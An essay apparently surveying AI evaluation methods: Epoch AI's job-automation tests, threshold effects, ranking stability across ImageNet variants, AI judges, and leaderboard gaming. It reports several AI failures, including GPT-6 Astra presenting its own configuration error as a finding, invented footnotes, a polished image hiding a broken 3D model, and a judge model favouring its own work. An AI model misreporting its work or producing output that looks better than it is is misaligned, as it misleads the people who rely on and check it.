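Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has run similar tests on its employees' work. In *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026), senior researcher Anson Ho tested AI systems on three tasks from his job, and they failed all three. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had to rebuild a web page that lets readers run a complex economic model. Its page worked but gave wrong predictions and lacked some features. ChatGPT Atlas copied the main text of an article to a newsletter site but invented the footnotes.

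The third task was to write an article from survey data. Claude Opus 4.5's first draft left out graphs, links and some of the survey questions. Ho gave it two rounds of feedback, about 40 comments in all, and it added the graphs and links. The revised draft was better than the first, but it saved him no work, because so many small errors remained that he would rather have rewritten the article from scratch.

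In a larger test in October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, scored six models on five categories of staff work, such as graphic design and planning research. Each task had a rubric listing what Epoch would check in an employee's work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting 65 percent of the rubric items on average. Hong and colleagues still call 65 percent "a failed task", because Epoch would have rejected every piece or sent it back for changes if a person had submitted it.

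They also warn that meeting 65 percent of the rubric items may not mean overcoming 65 percent of the difficulty. The models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into usable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit for the tested models too low, and 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. This mistake might count as one missed rubric item among many, but it makes the experiment's main conclusion wrong.

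Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that the same two models also had the highest scores on Epoch's capability index, which combines many benchmarks. In November Epoch repeated the work test with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that six models, including the two at the top of the index, all fell short of the standard for employees.

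The results were all failures partly because of how Epoch chose its tasks. Hong and colleagues had included a basic chart-making task, but they removed it because Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. The published average leaves out the chart task, which showed the clearest improvement in the exercise. If testers drop each task once a model can do it, models will always fail the remaining tasks, however many they have learned to do.

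### Why gains below a threshold look sudden

Suppose a task has 20 parts, and a client accepts the work only if all 20 are right. If the system has the same chance p of getting each part right, and its mistakes are independent of each other, then

P(all 20 right) = p^20

| Success on each part | Average number right, of 20 | Chance that all 20 are right |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 13 | 0.02% |
| 80% | 16 | 1.2% |
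| 90% | 18 | 12% |
| 95% | 19 | 36% |
| 99% | 19.8 | 82% |

Going from 65 to 80 percent on each part is a large improvement, but in 100 attempts the client would probably see one finished task instead of none. Going from 90 to 99 percent adds fewer than two correct parts on average but raises the completion rate by 70 percentage points. A system needs to get about 96.6 percent of the parts right to complete half its tasks. Steady progress on the parts therefore looks like a long period of failure followed by a jump.

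Real mistakes are rarely independent. A system may get all 20 parts right or all 20 wrong depending on whether it understands the brief. If every task went entirely right or entirely wrong, a system that got 65 percent of the parts right would also complete 65 percent of the tasks. Some parts may also be much harder than others. A system that always gets 13 parts right and always fails the same seven also averages 65 percent, but it won't complete any task until it learns to do those seven. So nobody can tell from Epoch's 65 percent how close the models are to finishing a task.

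The percentage scale also makes progress on the Remote Labor Index look more sudden. The best automation rate rose by about 13 points in the eight months to July 2026, then by about 25 points in the next four. The odds of success (successes divided by failures) rose about sevenfold in the first period and nearly fourfold in the second, or roughly 28 percent a month and then 39 percent a month. Progress sped up on this measure too, but much less than the rise in points suggests.

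### The dispute over sudden abilities

AI researchers had a similar argument about language models a few years earlier. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jason Wei and colleagues (2022) collected tasks on which smaller models did no better than chance and larger ones did well, and they called abilities found only in the larger models "emergent". If such jumps were real and unpredictable, developers could not tell from small models what a larger one could do.

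Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from the scoring. They tested models of the GPT-3 family on arithmetic, such as multiplying two-digit numbers. Ability seemed to appear suddenly in the largest models when they counted only exactly correct answers, but the same outputs improved smoothly with model size when they counted the wrong symbols in each answer. Their explanation follows the same reasoning as the 20-part calculation, with each symbol of the answer as a part that must be correct.

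Schaeffer and colleagues tested the explanation in other ways. With many more test questions, even the small models gave exact answers slightly more often than chance, so the ability had been there at a level that small tests could not detect. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models, more than 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One required an exact match, and the other gave credit only if the model rated the correct choice highest. They also produced sudden "abilities" in image models by choosing a strict enough rule.

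Wei replied in a 2023 essay that exact scoring is right for some tasks. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and a close answer like 37 is no use. This is a good defence of exact scoring when the user needs an exact answer, but it doesn't answer Schaeffer's point about prediction, since a researcher who wants advance warning can still track the smoother measure.

Later work showed that smoother measures have limits. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by their error in predicting text during training. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until this error fell below a certain value, even when performance was scored continuously. Schaeffer and other colleagues (2024) found that scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to predict partly because they depend on the probability a model gives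 to each wrong answer as well as the right one.

Some sudden gains result from the scoring rule, while others remain after the rule changes. In either case, a person who needs completed work will experience a jump. Smoother measures mainly help researchers predict the jump, if they know which measure to watch.

### Does a lead below the threshold predict who will cross it?

If partial gains lead to success, the systems ranked highest while all are failing should be among the first to succeed. The Remote Labor Index allows a small test. Four companies with agents in the October 2025 launch results had newer ones on the leaderboard by July 2026. At launch, the order by each company's best Elo rating was Manus, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In July, the order by best automation rate was Anthropic, OpenAI, Manus and Google. Anthropic had risen from third to first, while Manus had fallen from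 first to third, with an automation rate of 2.9 percent. The launch ratings were not a useful guide to which company would pull ahead. However, four companies are too few to settle the question, and their software and budgets had also changed.

A race for driverless vehicles is a better case for watching the leaders. In March 2004 DARPA offered a million dollars to the team whose vehicle drove itself over a desert course of about 142 miles in the shortest time, within a set limit. Fifteen vehicles set out. Sandstorm, built at Carnegie Mellon University, went furthest but got stuck after about 7 miles, or 5 percent of the course, and DARPA awarded no prize. In October 2005 DARPA ran the race again over 132 miles, and five vehicles finished, four of them within the ten-hour limit.

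Sandstorm, which had gone furthest in 2004, was one of the five vehicles that finished the second race. It came second, about 11 minutes behind Stanford University's Stanley, which had not entered the first race. Of the 23 vehicles in the second race, 22 went further than Sandstorm had gone in 2004. Judged by the pass mark, every vehicle failed in 2004, yet five succeeded 19 months later. Someone who went by the 2004 ranking would have picked out one of those five, though not the winner. Neither measure would have let them foresee how much the whole field was about to improve.

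The Loebner Prize was a contest, held in most years from 1991 to 2019, for programs that tried to pass as human in typed conversation. Each time, the organisers gave a bronze medal to the most human-like program. They reserved larger prizes for a program that judges could not tell from a person. The chatbot Mitsuku won the bronze medal five times, but no program ever won the larger prizes.

The Harvard computer scientist Stuart Shieber criticised the Loebner contest in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994). He compared it to a prize for human flight offered centuries before anyone had the technology, which people would win by jumping with better springs. In a short chat, programs could do well by making jokes or changing the subject when they did not understand, but those skills did not lead to real conversation. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a similar test in 2025, in which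 they told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a particular character, and judges took it for the human 73 percent of the time. GPT-4.5 is a large language model trained on huge amounts of text, and it owes little to the hand-written scripts that had won most of the Loebner medals.

The outcomes may have differed because the contests measured different things. A vehicle that drives 7 miles has done part of the task and needs many of the same abilities for the next 7, whereas a program that skilfully changes the subject has avoided the task. This difference is easier to see in hindsight. In 2004 a sceptic could have said that Sandstorm was handling only the easy start of the course, and in 2000 an optimist could have said that chatbots were one good idea away from conversation.

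The Remote Labor Index looks closer to the desert race, because its judges choose the work that is nearer to what a client would accept, and the field as a whole went on to complete far more projects. But judges may also prefer a failure that only looks better. On the bathroom project in the July report, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture, but the 3D model it was meant to show was badly formed and had no textures. A judge who looked only at the picture would have rated the work too highly.

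### Does only finished work count?

One view is that a failed task has no value, however close the system came. A client who ordered an 8-minute video cannot use 8 seconds of it. The index's measure of cost savings reflects this view, since it records no saving on a project that an agent fails. Hong and colleagues suggest that AI has affected the economy less than people would expect from its benchmark scores because someone still has to find and fix every mistake. They suggest that this work ends, task by task, only when a model meets the full standard. For example, Epoch partly automated their chart-making task only after the model could usually do it alone.

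The best argument that it has improved is that people often finish work that someone else has started. Suppose a job takes a professional 10 hours and checking an AI's draft takes 1 hour. If the draft then needs 3 hours of repairs, the professional finishes in 4 hours and saves 6, even though the draft did not meet the client's standard. An older system whose draft needed 8 hours of repairs would save only 1 hour. Both systems have an automation rate of zero on this job, but the newer one saves the professional six times as much time.

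On the opposing view, partial gains count even before the work is usable, because developers can use them to judge which methods are worth pursuing. Developers need this information most when every system is failing, which is when a pass rate is least informative. If funding for another race had depended on a vehicle completing the desert course, the programme would have ended in 2004. The Loebner Prize is the best argument against this view, because it shows that a contest can keep rewarding partial success for decades while its winners get no closer to the goal.

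A partial improvement also saves time only if the draft becomes quicker to repair than to replace. In the 10-hour example, a professional who receives a draft needing 12 hours of repairs would do better to start again, and has already lost an hour checking it. Cutting the repairs from 20 hours to 12 would raise the draft's rank but save no time. Even after 40 comments, Ho's article would have taken longer to repair than to write from scratch. Neither the Elo ratings nor Epoch's rubric scores can identify this threshold, because neither measures how long a person would take to correct the work. Checking can also become harder as the work improves. A reviewer can reject an empty file in a second, but GPT-6 Astra's experiment would mislead anyone who did not ask why 22 percent of the runs had returned no answer.

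## Why does the order of systems hold up when their scores do not?

The pass rates in the Remote Labor Index and in Epoch AI's tests depend on which tasks and judges the testers chose, but the order of the systems may depend on those choices much less. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, makes this argument in an article for the institute. He accepts most criticisms of benchmarks, including that researchers tune models to the test and that scores often fail to carry over to real use. But he writes that when researchers repeat a comparison on new data, the ranking usually stays the same while the scores change. He therefore calls rankings the "primary scientific export" of benchmarks. On this view, a benchmark can show which of two methods is better even if neither score is reliable.

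### Rebuilding ImageNet

Most of the evidence comes from ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs that dominated research on image recognition in the 2010s. In its standard version, a model assigns each photograph to one of 1,000 classes, such as "Irish terrier". Researchers competed on the same test images for years, so they might have built models that worked well only on those images.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked this by building a new test set the same way as the old one. They took photographs uploaded to the website Flickr in a similar period and paid online workers to pick out those that showed each class. They ran existing models on 10,000 of the new images. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, which they equate with about five years of progress, but the order of the models barely changed. The table shows some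 of the models and their ranks in the full list.

| Model | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet (large) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet (large) | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1% | 65.3% | 30 | 30 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

A different system took first place, but the old and new leaders were only 0.4 points apart on the old images and level on the new ones. With 10,000 images, chance alone can move a score by about a point.

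Each point of accuracy that models gained on the old test went with a gain of about 1.1 points on the new one. If researchers had merely fitted their models to the old images, the later models would have gained little on the new ones. Recht and colleagues think the new images were a little harder. They also built two other test sets from the same pool of photographs, changing only the rule for choosing among correctly labelled images. On the set made of the images that the most workers had picked, accuracy was 2 points higher than on the original test, whereas on the first new set it was 12 points lower. Changing the selection rule therefore moved the scores by about 14 points, roughly the gap between the weakest and strongest neural networks that came after AlexNet.

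### ImageNot

The rebuilt test set closely resembled the old one. *ImageNot* (Salaudeen and Hardt, 2024) instead used a dataset designed to be as different from ImageNet as possible. It has 1,000 classes that do not overlap with ImageNet's, each with 1,000 pictures from a huge collection of captioned web images. A program matched the captions to the classes and nobody checked the results, so many labels are wrong. The two datasets look so different that a neural network correctly identified which one an image came from 97 percent of the time.

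Recht and colleagues had tested models already trained on ImageNet. Salaudeen and Hardt trained nine network designs from scratch on the new data, ranging from AlexNet, which set off the boom in neural networks in 2012, to some of the most accurate recent designs. They knew which order to expect and could have kept adjusting the training until it appeared, so they decided in advance to give every design the same limited amount of tuning. The nine designs ranked in exactly the same order as on ImageNet.

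The designs' accuracy ranged from about 0.4 to 0.6 on the second dataset, compared with 0.57 to 0.85 on ImageNet. The best design was about 1.5 times as accurate as AlexNet on both datasets, and the relative gains of the other designs also matched closely. Someone who knew only the ImageNet results could have predicted the order and the relative gains, but would have overestimated the best design's accuracy by about 25 percentage points.

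Each of these nine designs was a notable change from earlier ones, so their order may be easier to reproduce than the order of close variants. When Salaudeen and Hardt trained them on CIFAR-10, a smaller set of tiny images, the margins of error overlapped for most of the best designs.

Salaudeen and Hardt limit their conclusion to benchmarks used to develop better methods. They warn against assuming that it extends to other uses, such as measuring how capable a model is.

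### From a score to a claim of progress

Between 2010 and 2015, the lowest error rate in the ImageNet competition fell from 28.2 percent to 3.57 percent. Many researchers concluded that computers had become much better at classifying images. Freiesleben and Zezulka break this conclusion into three inferences and check the evidence for each.

The first is generalization, the step from the test images to others from the same source. After years of reuse, the models were less independent of the test images than this step requires. The results on the rebuilt test set are somewhat reassuring, because the order held up and the later models kept their advantage. Freiesleben and Zezulka consider this step well supported, though they still list the reuse as a concern.

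Extrapolation is the step from ImageNet to other image benchmarks and other scoring rules. Claims about error rates are hard to extend this way because scores drop sharply even after small changes to the images, but the order of the models changes much less. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite a 2019 study by Simon Kornblith and colleagues, who tried 16 ImageNet models on other datasets and found nearly the same order. Different scoring rules also gave similar orders, although the gaps between models shrank when experts allowed several correct labels for each image.

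The last step, conceptualization, goes from benchmarks to image classification in general, and it depends more on argument than on data. About a fifth of ImageNet's pictures have more than one plausible label, but only one counts. The competition allowed five guesses per picture, so a model shown a miniature schnauzer got full marks for guessing "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan". It got none for guessing two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign, even if the dog was sitting in a street.

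A conclusion that needs all three steps is only as secure as the weakest one. The claim that models misclassify 3.57 percent of images fails at extrapolation, but the claim that the 2015 models are better than the 2010 models passes that step, because other tests mostly rank the models in the same order. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet can support claims about rankings, and that this is enough for tracking engineering progress.

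A claim about rankings is easier to support partly because it is a weaker claim. But the order isn't always the more stable result. In the Fragile Families Challenge, the top-ranked model often changed under resampling, so the safer finding was that all the models scored poorly. An order is reliable only if the gaps between systems are large compared with the noise.

### Why a shared distortion cancels

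Suppose that a test adds the same distortion b to every system's score, plus a distortion e that differs between systems. If L is the true level and M is the measured score, then for systems i and j

Mi = Li + b + ei

Mj = Lj + b + ej

Mi − Mj = (Li − Lj) + (ei − ej)

The shared distortion b cancels when one system's score is subtracted from the other's. If two systems should score 70 and 60 and a harsh judge takes 20 points from each, they get 50 and 40, and the better one still ranks first. If the judge takes 32 points from the better system and 20 from the other, they get 38 and 40, and the order is wrong. The order stays correct as long as the unshared distortions differ by less than the true gap between the systems.

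Some shared distortions change the gaps between scores but preserve their order. Suppose 20 percent of a test's labels are wrong at random. With 1,000 classes, a model will almost never match a wrong label by luck, so a model that would score 90 percent with correct labels scores about 72, and one that would score 80 scores about 64. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 8, so testers need more images to detect it, but the order is the same. This would explain why ImageNot's many wrong labels did so little harm to the ranking.

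Harder images can work in a similar way. Recht and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which each system has a skill and each image has a difficulty. If all the images in a test are equally difficult, then

accuracy = Φ(skill − difficulty)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

| Skill | Accuracy at difficulty 0 | Accuracy at difficulty 0.4 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
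| 1.0 | 84.1% | 72.6% | 11.5 points |
| 0.5 | 69.1% | 54.0% | 15.1 points |
| 0 | 50.0% | 34.5% | 15.5 points |

All three systems lose accuracy but keep their order, and the most skilled loses least, as happened on the rebuilt ImageNet test. Recht and colleagues stress that this is an illustration and may not be the true explanation.

It also assumes that images which are hard for one model are hard for the others. Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, found good evidence for this when they compared pairs of models from a set of 66 ImageNet models. The stronger model in a pair usually got right nearly everything that the weaker one did. The images that only the weaker model got right made up less than 9 percent of the total for every pair, and less than 5 percent for about three-quarters of the pairs.

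Suppose that model A solves 60 of 100 questions and model B solves the same 60 plus 10 others. A new test with any mix of these questions can't put A ahead, because A solves none that B misses. Now suppose that A and B have the same totals, 60 and 70, but make their mistakes independently. Then only A solves about 18 of the questions, and only B solves about 28. If a new test has twice as many questions of the kind that only A solves, A solves 36 that B misses and takes the lead, since B solves only 28 that A misses. In an example from Mania and Sra, a shift about as large as the one between the old and new ImageNet tests moves two models with independent errors from 60 and 70 percent to 64.6 and 57.3 percent.

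So the order may hold only because the systems are similar. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar et al., 2020) compared the models with people, a different kind of system, and found that people did equally well on the old and new images, while every model did worse on the new ones. Because the new images affected the models similarly but did not affect people, the ranking of models barely changed while every model's score fell relative to the human one. This is a problem for any threshold based on human performance, because a model could meet it on the old images and miss it on the new ones.

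### AI judges

Developers increasingly use AI models to judge the work of other AI models because human judges are slow and expensive. With AI judges too, the ranking of systems is stable but their scores are not.

The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index. The judge opens a model's work and a professional's work in real applications and decides whether a client would accept the model's version. The testers set the judge's pass mark so that it accepted about the same share of four earlier models' work as people had. They then gave it work from two newer models.

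| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models together | 3.3% | about 3% | about 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 11.7 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 10.5 points |

The judge's ranking of the models had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the human ranking, where 1 means an identical order. But the judge accepted more than twice as much of the new models' work as people did. The Center for AI Safety concludes that such a judge is useful for tracking relative progress but can't replace people for measuring absolute capability.

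The two new models kept their order by a small margin. The judge overscored both by more than 10 points, and this shared error cancels out when the models are compared. But it overscored GPT-5.5, the trailing model, by about 1.2 points more than the other, which cut the true gap of 2.1 points by more than half. On 240 projects, the leading model was ahead by 20 to 15 in the human count and by 45 to 43 in the judge's count.

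The judge scored the older models about right but was far too generous to the newer ones. The order held only because the newer models really were better, so the error exaggerated a true lead. The Center for AI Safety's explanation is that judging this work requires skilful use of professional software, which is still difficult for AI agents. A judge that doesn't open the 3D model will miss a faked picture like the one GPT-5.5 made of the redesigned bathroom. If a future model improved only at making such pictures, the same judge might still rank it higher.

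Even a correct order holds only when all the scores come from the same judge. People accepted 15.8 percent of Claude Fable 5's projects, while the AI judge's figure for GPT-5.5 was 17.9 percent. Comparing those two figures would rank GPT-5.5 first, although it is the weaker model.

*K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested how far three AI judges agree. The researchers work at K-Dense, which runs an AI service for scientists, and they took the opening requests, with any attached files, from 178 real user sessions. Nine models attempted every request, producing 1,602 pieces of work. Each judge scored every piece from 0 to 10 without being told which model produced it. A score of 8 means a scientist in the field would accept the work with minor edits.

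The three judges ranked the models in nearly the same order, with an agreement of 0.955 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). But GPT-5.6 Sol, the strictest judge, rated 22.2 percent of the work fully successful, while Qwen3.8-Max, the most lenient, gave that rating to 48.9 percent. The number of models that averaged at least 8 also differed by judge.

| Judge | Average for all nine models | Average for GPT-5.6 Sol | Average for Claude Opus 5 | Models reaching 8 |
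|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 6.38 | 8.20 | 8.29 | 2 |
| Grok 4.5 | 6.24 | 8.01 | 8.15 | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.37 | 7.90 | 6.40 | 0 |

A company that wanted a model of acceptable quality would have two to choose from according to two of the judges, and none according to the third. On the three judges' combined average, only GPT-5.6 Sol meets that standard, with a score of 8.04.

A distortion that favours one system can change the order, as it did for first place. GPT-5.6 Sol was both a judge and a contestant, and it was the only judge to rank itself first. Brueckner and colleagues estimate that it favoured its own work by 0.83 points, after allowing for its general strictness and for the quality of the work as the other judges saw it. That is about twice its combined lead of 0.42 over Claude Opus 5. Its strictness lowered almost everyone's scores and had little effect on the ranking,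 but its leniency towards itself put it in first place. Brueckner and colleagues therefore treat the top of the table as unresolved.

No person scored any of the work, so nobody knows which judge's scores are closest to those a scientist would give. The judges' agreement of 0.955 on order shows that the order doesn't depend much on which of them did the scoring, but it doesn't show that the order is right. If all three judges overrate confident writing, for example, they will agree with one another while ranking models that write confidently too high. Checking the order would require comparing it with the opinions of scientists.

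### Where the order breaks down

ImageNet, its rebuilt version and ImageNot all consist of pictures from the web. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, asked whether the order also holds for images collected for a practical purpose. They tested 19 ImageNet models on six such datasets: wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, eye scans of people with diabetes, microscope images of proteins, skin lesions, diseased cassava leaves and satellite images. They trained each model further on each dataset, with extensive tuning.

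Models that scored higher on ImageNet tended to score higher on the other datasets when the comparison included weak models such as AlexNet. Among models with more than 70 percent accuracy on ImageNet, the link nearly disappeared on four of the six datasets, where an extra 10 points on ImageNet went with at most an extra half point. The same 10 points went with about 1 extra point on the wildlife photographs and 3 on the protein images.

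The satellite images are weak evidence against Hardt, because nearly every model classified over 98.5 percent of them correctly, which left little room for improvement. The eye scans are better evidence, because the winners of a public competition did clearly better on them than any of Fang and colleagues' models, so improvement was possible. Extra training images and more varied versions of the existing ones improved the results, but moving from ResNet-50 to ResNet-152, which is more accurate on ImageNet, did not.

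Fang and colleagues repeated part of Kornblith's study with their own methods and again found a strong link between ImageNet and CIFAR-10, so their methods don't explain the difference. They suggest that ImageNet predicts results on other web images much better than it predicts results on specialised images. If so, Freiesleben and Zezulka's conclusion about rankings should be limited to something narrower than image classification in general. The formula for shared distortion assumes that both tests measure the same underlying level L. Telling terriers apart and grading eye disease may require partly different abilities, in which case two accurate tests can rank the same systems differently.

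Tests of whether language models keep their order have had mixed results. *Pander Score* (2026), which measures how far models defer to users' opinions, reports that changing the AI judge altered the order only among models that were statistically tied. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public services, tested 15 models on a summarising task with three versions of the instructions. More specific instructions raised scores for all models. The best and worst groups stayed apart, but models with similar scores in the middle often swapped places. The average agreement between the rankings implies that about 84 percent of pairs of models kept their order.

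The order held up less well when researchers changed the task itself. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) compared rankings on tests of common sense with rankings on tasks people might use the models for. Models typically moved six or seven places, and few were in the top three on both. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports a similar result for 21 AI models acting as judges on three benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 5th on a benchmark of agreement with human preferences to 19th on a benchmark of factual and logical correctness, while MiniMax M2.7 rose from 16th to 5th. The ranks changed partly because the benchmarks measured different abilities, and partly because the judges' scores on the preference benchmark were all within 13.5 points of each other, so small differences in score moved a judge many places.

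Hardt doubts that the stable rankings of the ImageNet years extend to language models. Developers train these models on huge amounts of web text, so one model may have had much more training relevant to a test than another, which distorts their scores unequally. Language models are also tested on many kinds of task, and benchmark designers have to combine the results into one ranking. Hardt notes that, with some popular ways of combining them, adding weak models can change the order of the strongest ones.

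## When does first place stop meaning better?

Hardt worries that some language models have had more practice for a test than others. Researchers can check this by giving every model the same practice and ranking the models again, which changes the order a good deal. Unequal practice is only one of the ways a system can come first without being better.

### Unequal practice

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) compared 56 language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of multi-step maths problems. They divided the models into those trained before November 2023 and those trained after, because around then developers began to report training on material that resembles benchmark tasks. This is different from training on the test questions themselves, which is generally regarded as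 cheating.

Among models trained with the same amount of computation, newer ones scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. Researchers then gave all 56 models the same extra training, using about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU and 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. The newer models' lead fell to about half a point on each benchmark, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

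The 600,000 maths problems may also have taught the older models mathematics, not just familiarity with the test, so those models may really have caught up. The GSM8K result has no check for this, but the MMLU result has one that involves no extra training. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues stopped listing the four options and measured which answer each model gave the highest probability as a continuation of the question. The newer models' lead almost disappeared. On two other benchmarks that normally use this method, the newer models had no lead until the researchers rewrote the questions as multiple choice, which gave them a lead of 11 to 12 points. Much of the newer models' advantage on MMLU was therefore skill at multiple choice.

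Unequal practice also distorts comparisons between developers. Before the extra training, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models outperformed Meta's Llama 2 models and the Pythia models, which did no better than chance. After it, no family outperformed the others for the amount of computation used.

*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) applied the same remedy to 61 models on 24 benchmarks. It measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average tau rose from 0.52 to 0.76, which means that agreement between two benchmarks rose from about 76 percent of pairs to about 88 percent on average.

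Outsiders can apply the remedy only to models they can train, and Zhang and colleagues left out models above 14 billion parameters to save computing. The results also depend on the practice material. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) trained one model on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets, and its accuracy on a maths test varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. Their alternative needs only one question with a known answer. The model then practises on the test questions without seeing the answers, and is rewarded when its response matches its own most common answer.

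In published results, specially trained maths models beat the model they were built from by an average of 27 points, but most of that advantage disappeared with this method. Models trained on the output of the stronger DeepSeek-R1 kept a lead, which suggests that they had learned more than the format.

The right ranking depends on what the buyer will do with the model. A company that plans to train a model further should prefer the ranking made after all the models have had equal practice. If a company will use the model as it comes, the practice the developer gave it is part of the product, and Zhang and colleagues accept that ordinary testing is still useful in that case.

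Developers' incentives also differ between the two kinds of test. *Leaderboard Incentives* treats developers as players in a game and proves that current benchmarks have no Nash equilibrium, a state in which no developer could gain by changing its strategy alone. If all models get equal practice before the test, then under mild conditions there is exactly one equilibrium, and it ranks the models by their underlying quality.

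### The best of many tries

A developer can also gain places by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best score. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that companies were doing this on Arena, a website where users rate chatbots. Arena let companies test unreleased models anonymously, and Meta tested 27 in March 2025, just before it released Llama 4. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on Arena.

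Suppose a developer tests several versions that all deserve a rating of 1200. Only a limited number of users vote on each version, so its score is partly luck. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, any one version has about a 16 percent chance of scoring 1210 or more. For N versions,

P(at least one scores 1210 or more) = 1 − 0.841^N

| Versions tested | Chance that one scores at least 1210 | Average score of the best |
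|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 1200 |
| 2 | 29% | 1206 |
| 10 | 82% | 1215 |
| 27 | 99% | 1220 |

A developer that tests 27 equally good versions can therefore expect to publish a score of about 1220, ahead of a rival whose only entry has a true score of 1215.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site by submitting two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them on the leaderboard. LMArena, the company behind the site, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two scores' margins of error overlap, so the difference could be chance. That is correct, but a developer can exploit chance differences by publishing only the higher score.

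The two sides disagree more seriously about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues' paper reports a simulated gain of about 50 points from 20 versions in one place and about 100 points from 10 versions in another. LMArena objected that these results depend on an arbitrary choice of how widely the scores vary. LMArena's own simulation, based on real votes, gave a gain of about 11 points from 50 versions with 3,000 votes. The calculation above gives the same answer if the standard deviation is 5 points instead of 10. An 11-point gain raises the expected score against an equal opponent only from 50 to 51.6 percent, but it can still move a model up a place or two where many models have similar scores.

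Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the larger estimate mixes luck with real differences between versions. If one version is better, finding it is part of a benchmark's purpose. This is a good defence as long as the public gets that version. But developers who enter only one model can't choose among versions, and Singh and colleagues show in a simulation that a weaker family of models can outrank a stronger one through such a choice. When they submitted two different versions of a larger Cohere model, the versions scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

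Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit each developer to, for example, three private versions at a time. LMArena replied that any developer may test several versions and that its policy had been public since March 2024. It promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. New votes are a good way to correct for luck because nobody has selected the model for doing well on them. If the old votes still count, though, luck still affects the score, and doubling the total with new votes only roughly halves that effect.

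New votes do not reveal the scores of the dropped versions. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, argued that hiding those scores deprives the public of useful evidence about how well a company builds models.

### When the leaders are tied

Luck can decide first place even if every developer enters only one model. When five equally good models take a test, each has a one in five chance of coming first, and the winner's score will on average be too high, just as it is when a developer picks the best of five private versions.

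*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated if the best models' scores are too close to tell apart reliably and are also near the highest score that seems achievable. If the scores are close together but low, it calls the benchmark stagnated. The Remote Labor Index looked stagnated at launch, but later models' scores on it were clearly different.

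They measured saturation on 60 language benchmarks by comparing the gap between first and fifth place with the gap that chance could produce:

R = (first score − fifth score) / standard error of the difference

saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is 1 when the two scores are equal and approaches 0 as the gap grows. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which Akhtar and colleagues count as high saturation.

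That count depends heavily on one setting. To stop a few huge benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues calculated the standard error as if each benchmark had only the square root of its number of questions. Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 questions, and the top model scores 92 percent and the fifth scores 90 percent. If the benchmark is treated as having 100 questions, the standard error is about 4 points and the index is 0.78, which counts as highly saturated. With all 10,000 questions, the standard error is 0.4 points and the index is practically zero. When they tried the full numbers, the benchmarks' ranking by saturation barely changed, but only 18 percent stayed in the same category out of five. Their comparisons between benchmarks are therefore more reliable than their claim that nearly half are saturated.

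Keeping the test questions secret did not seem to prevent saturation, although only eight of the benchmarks were private. Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated, but partly because the index depends on the standard error, which shrinks as questions are added.

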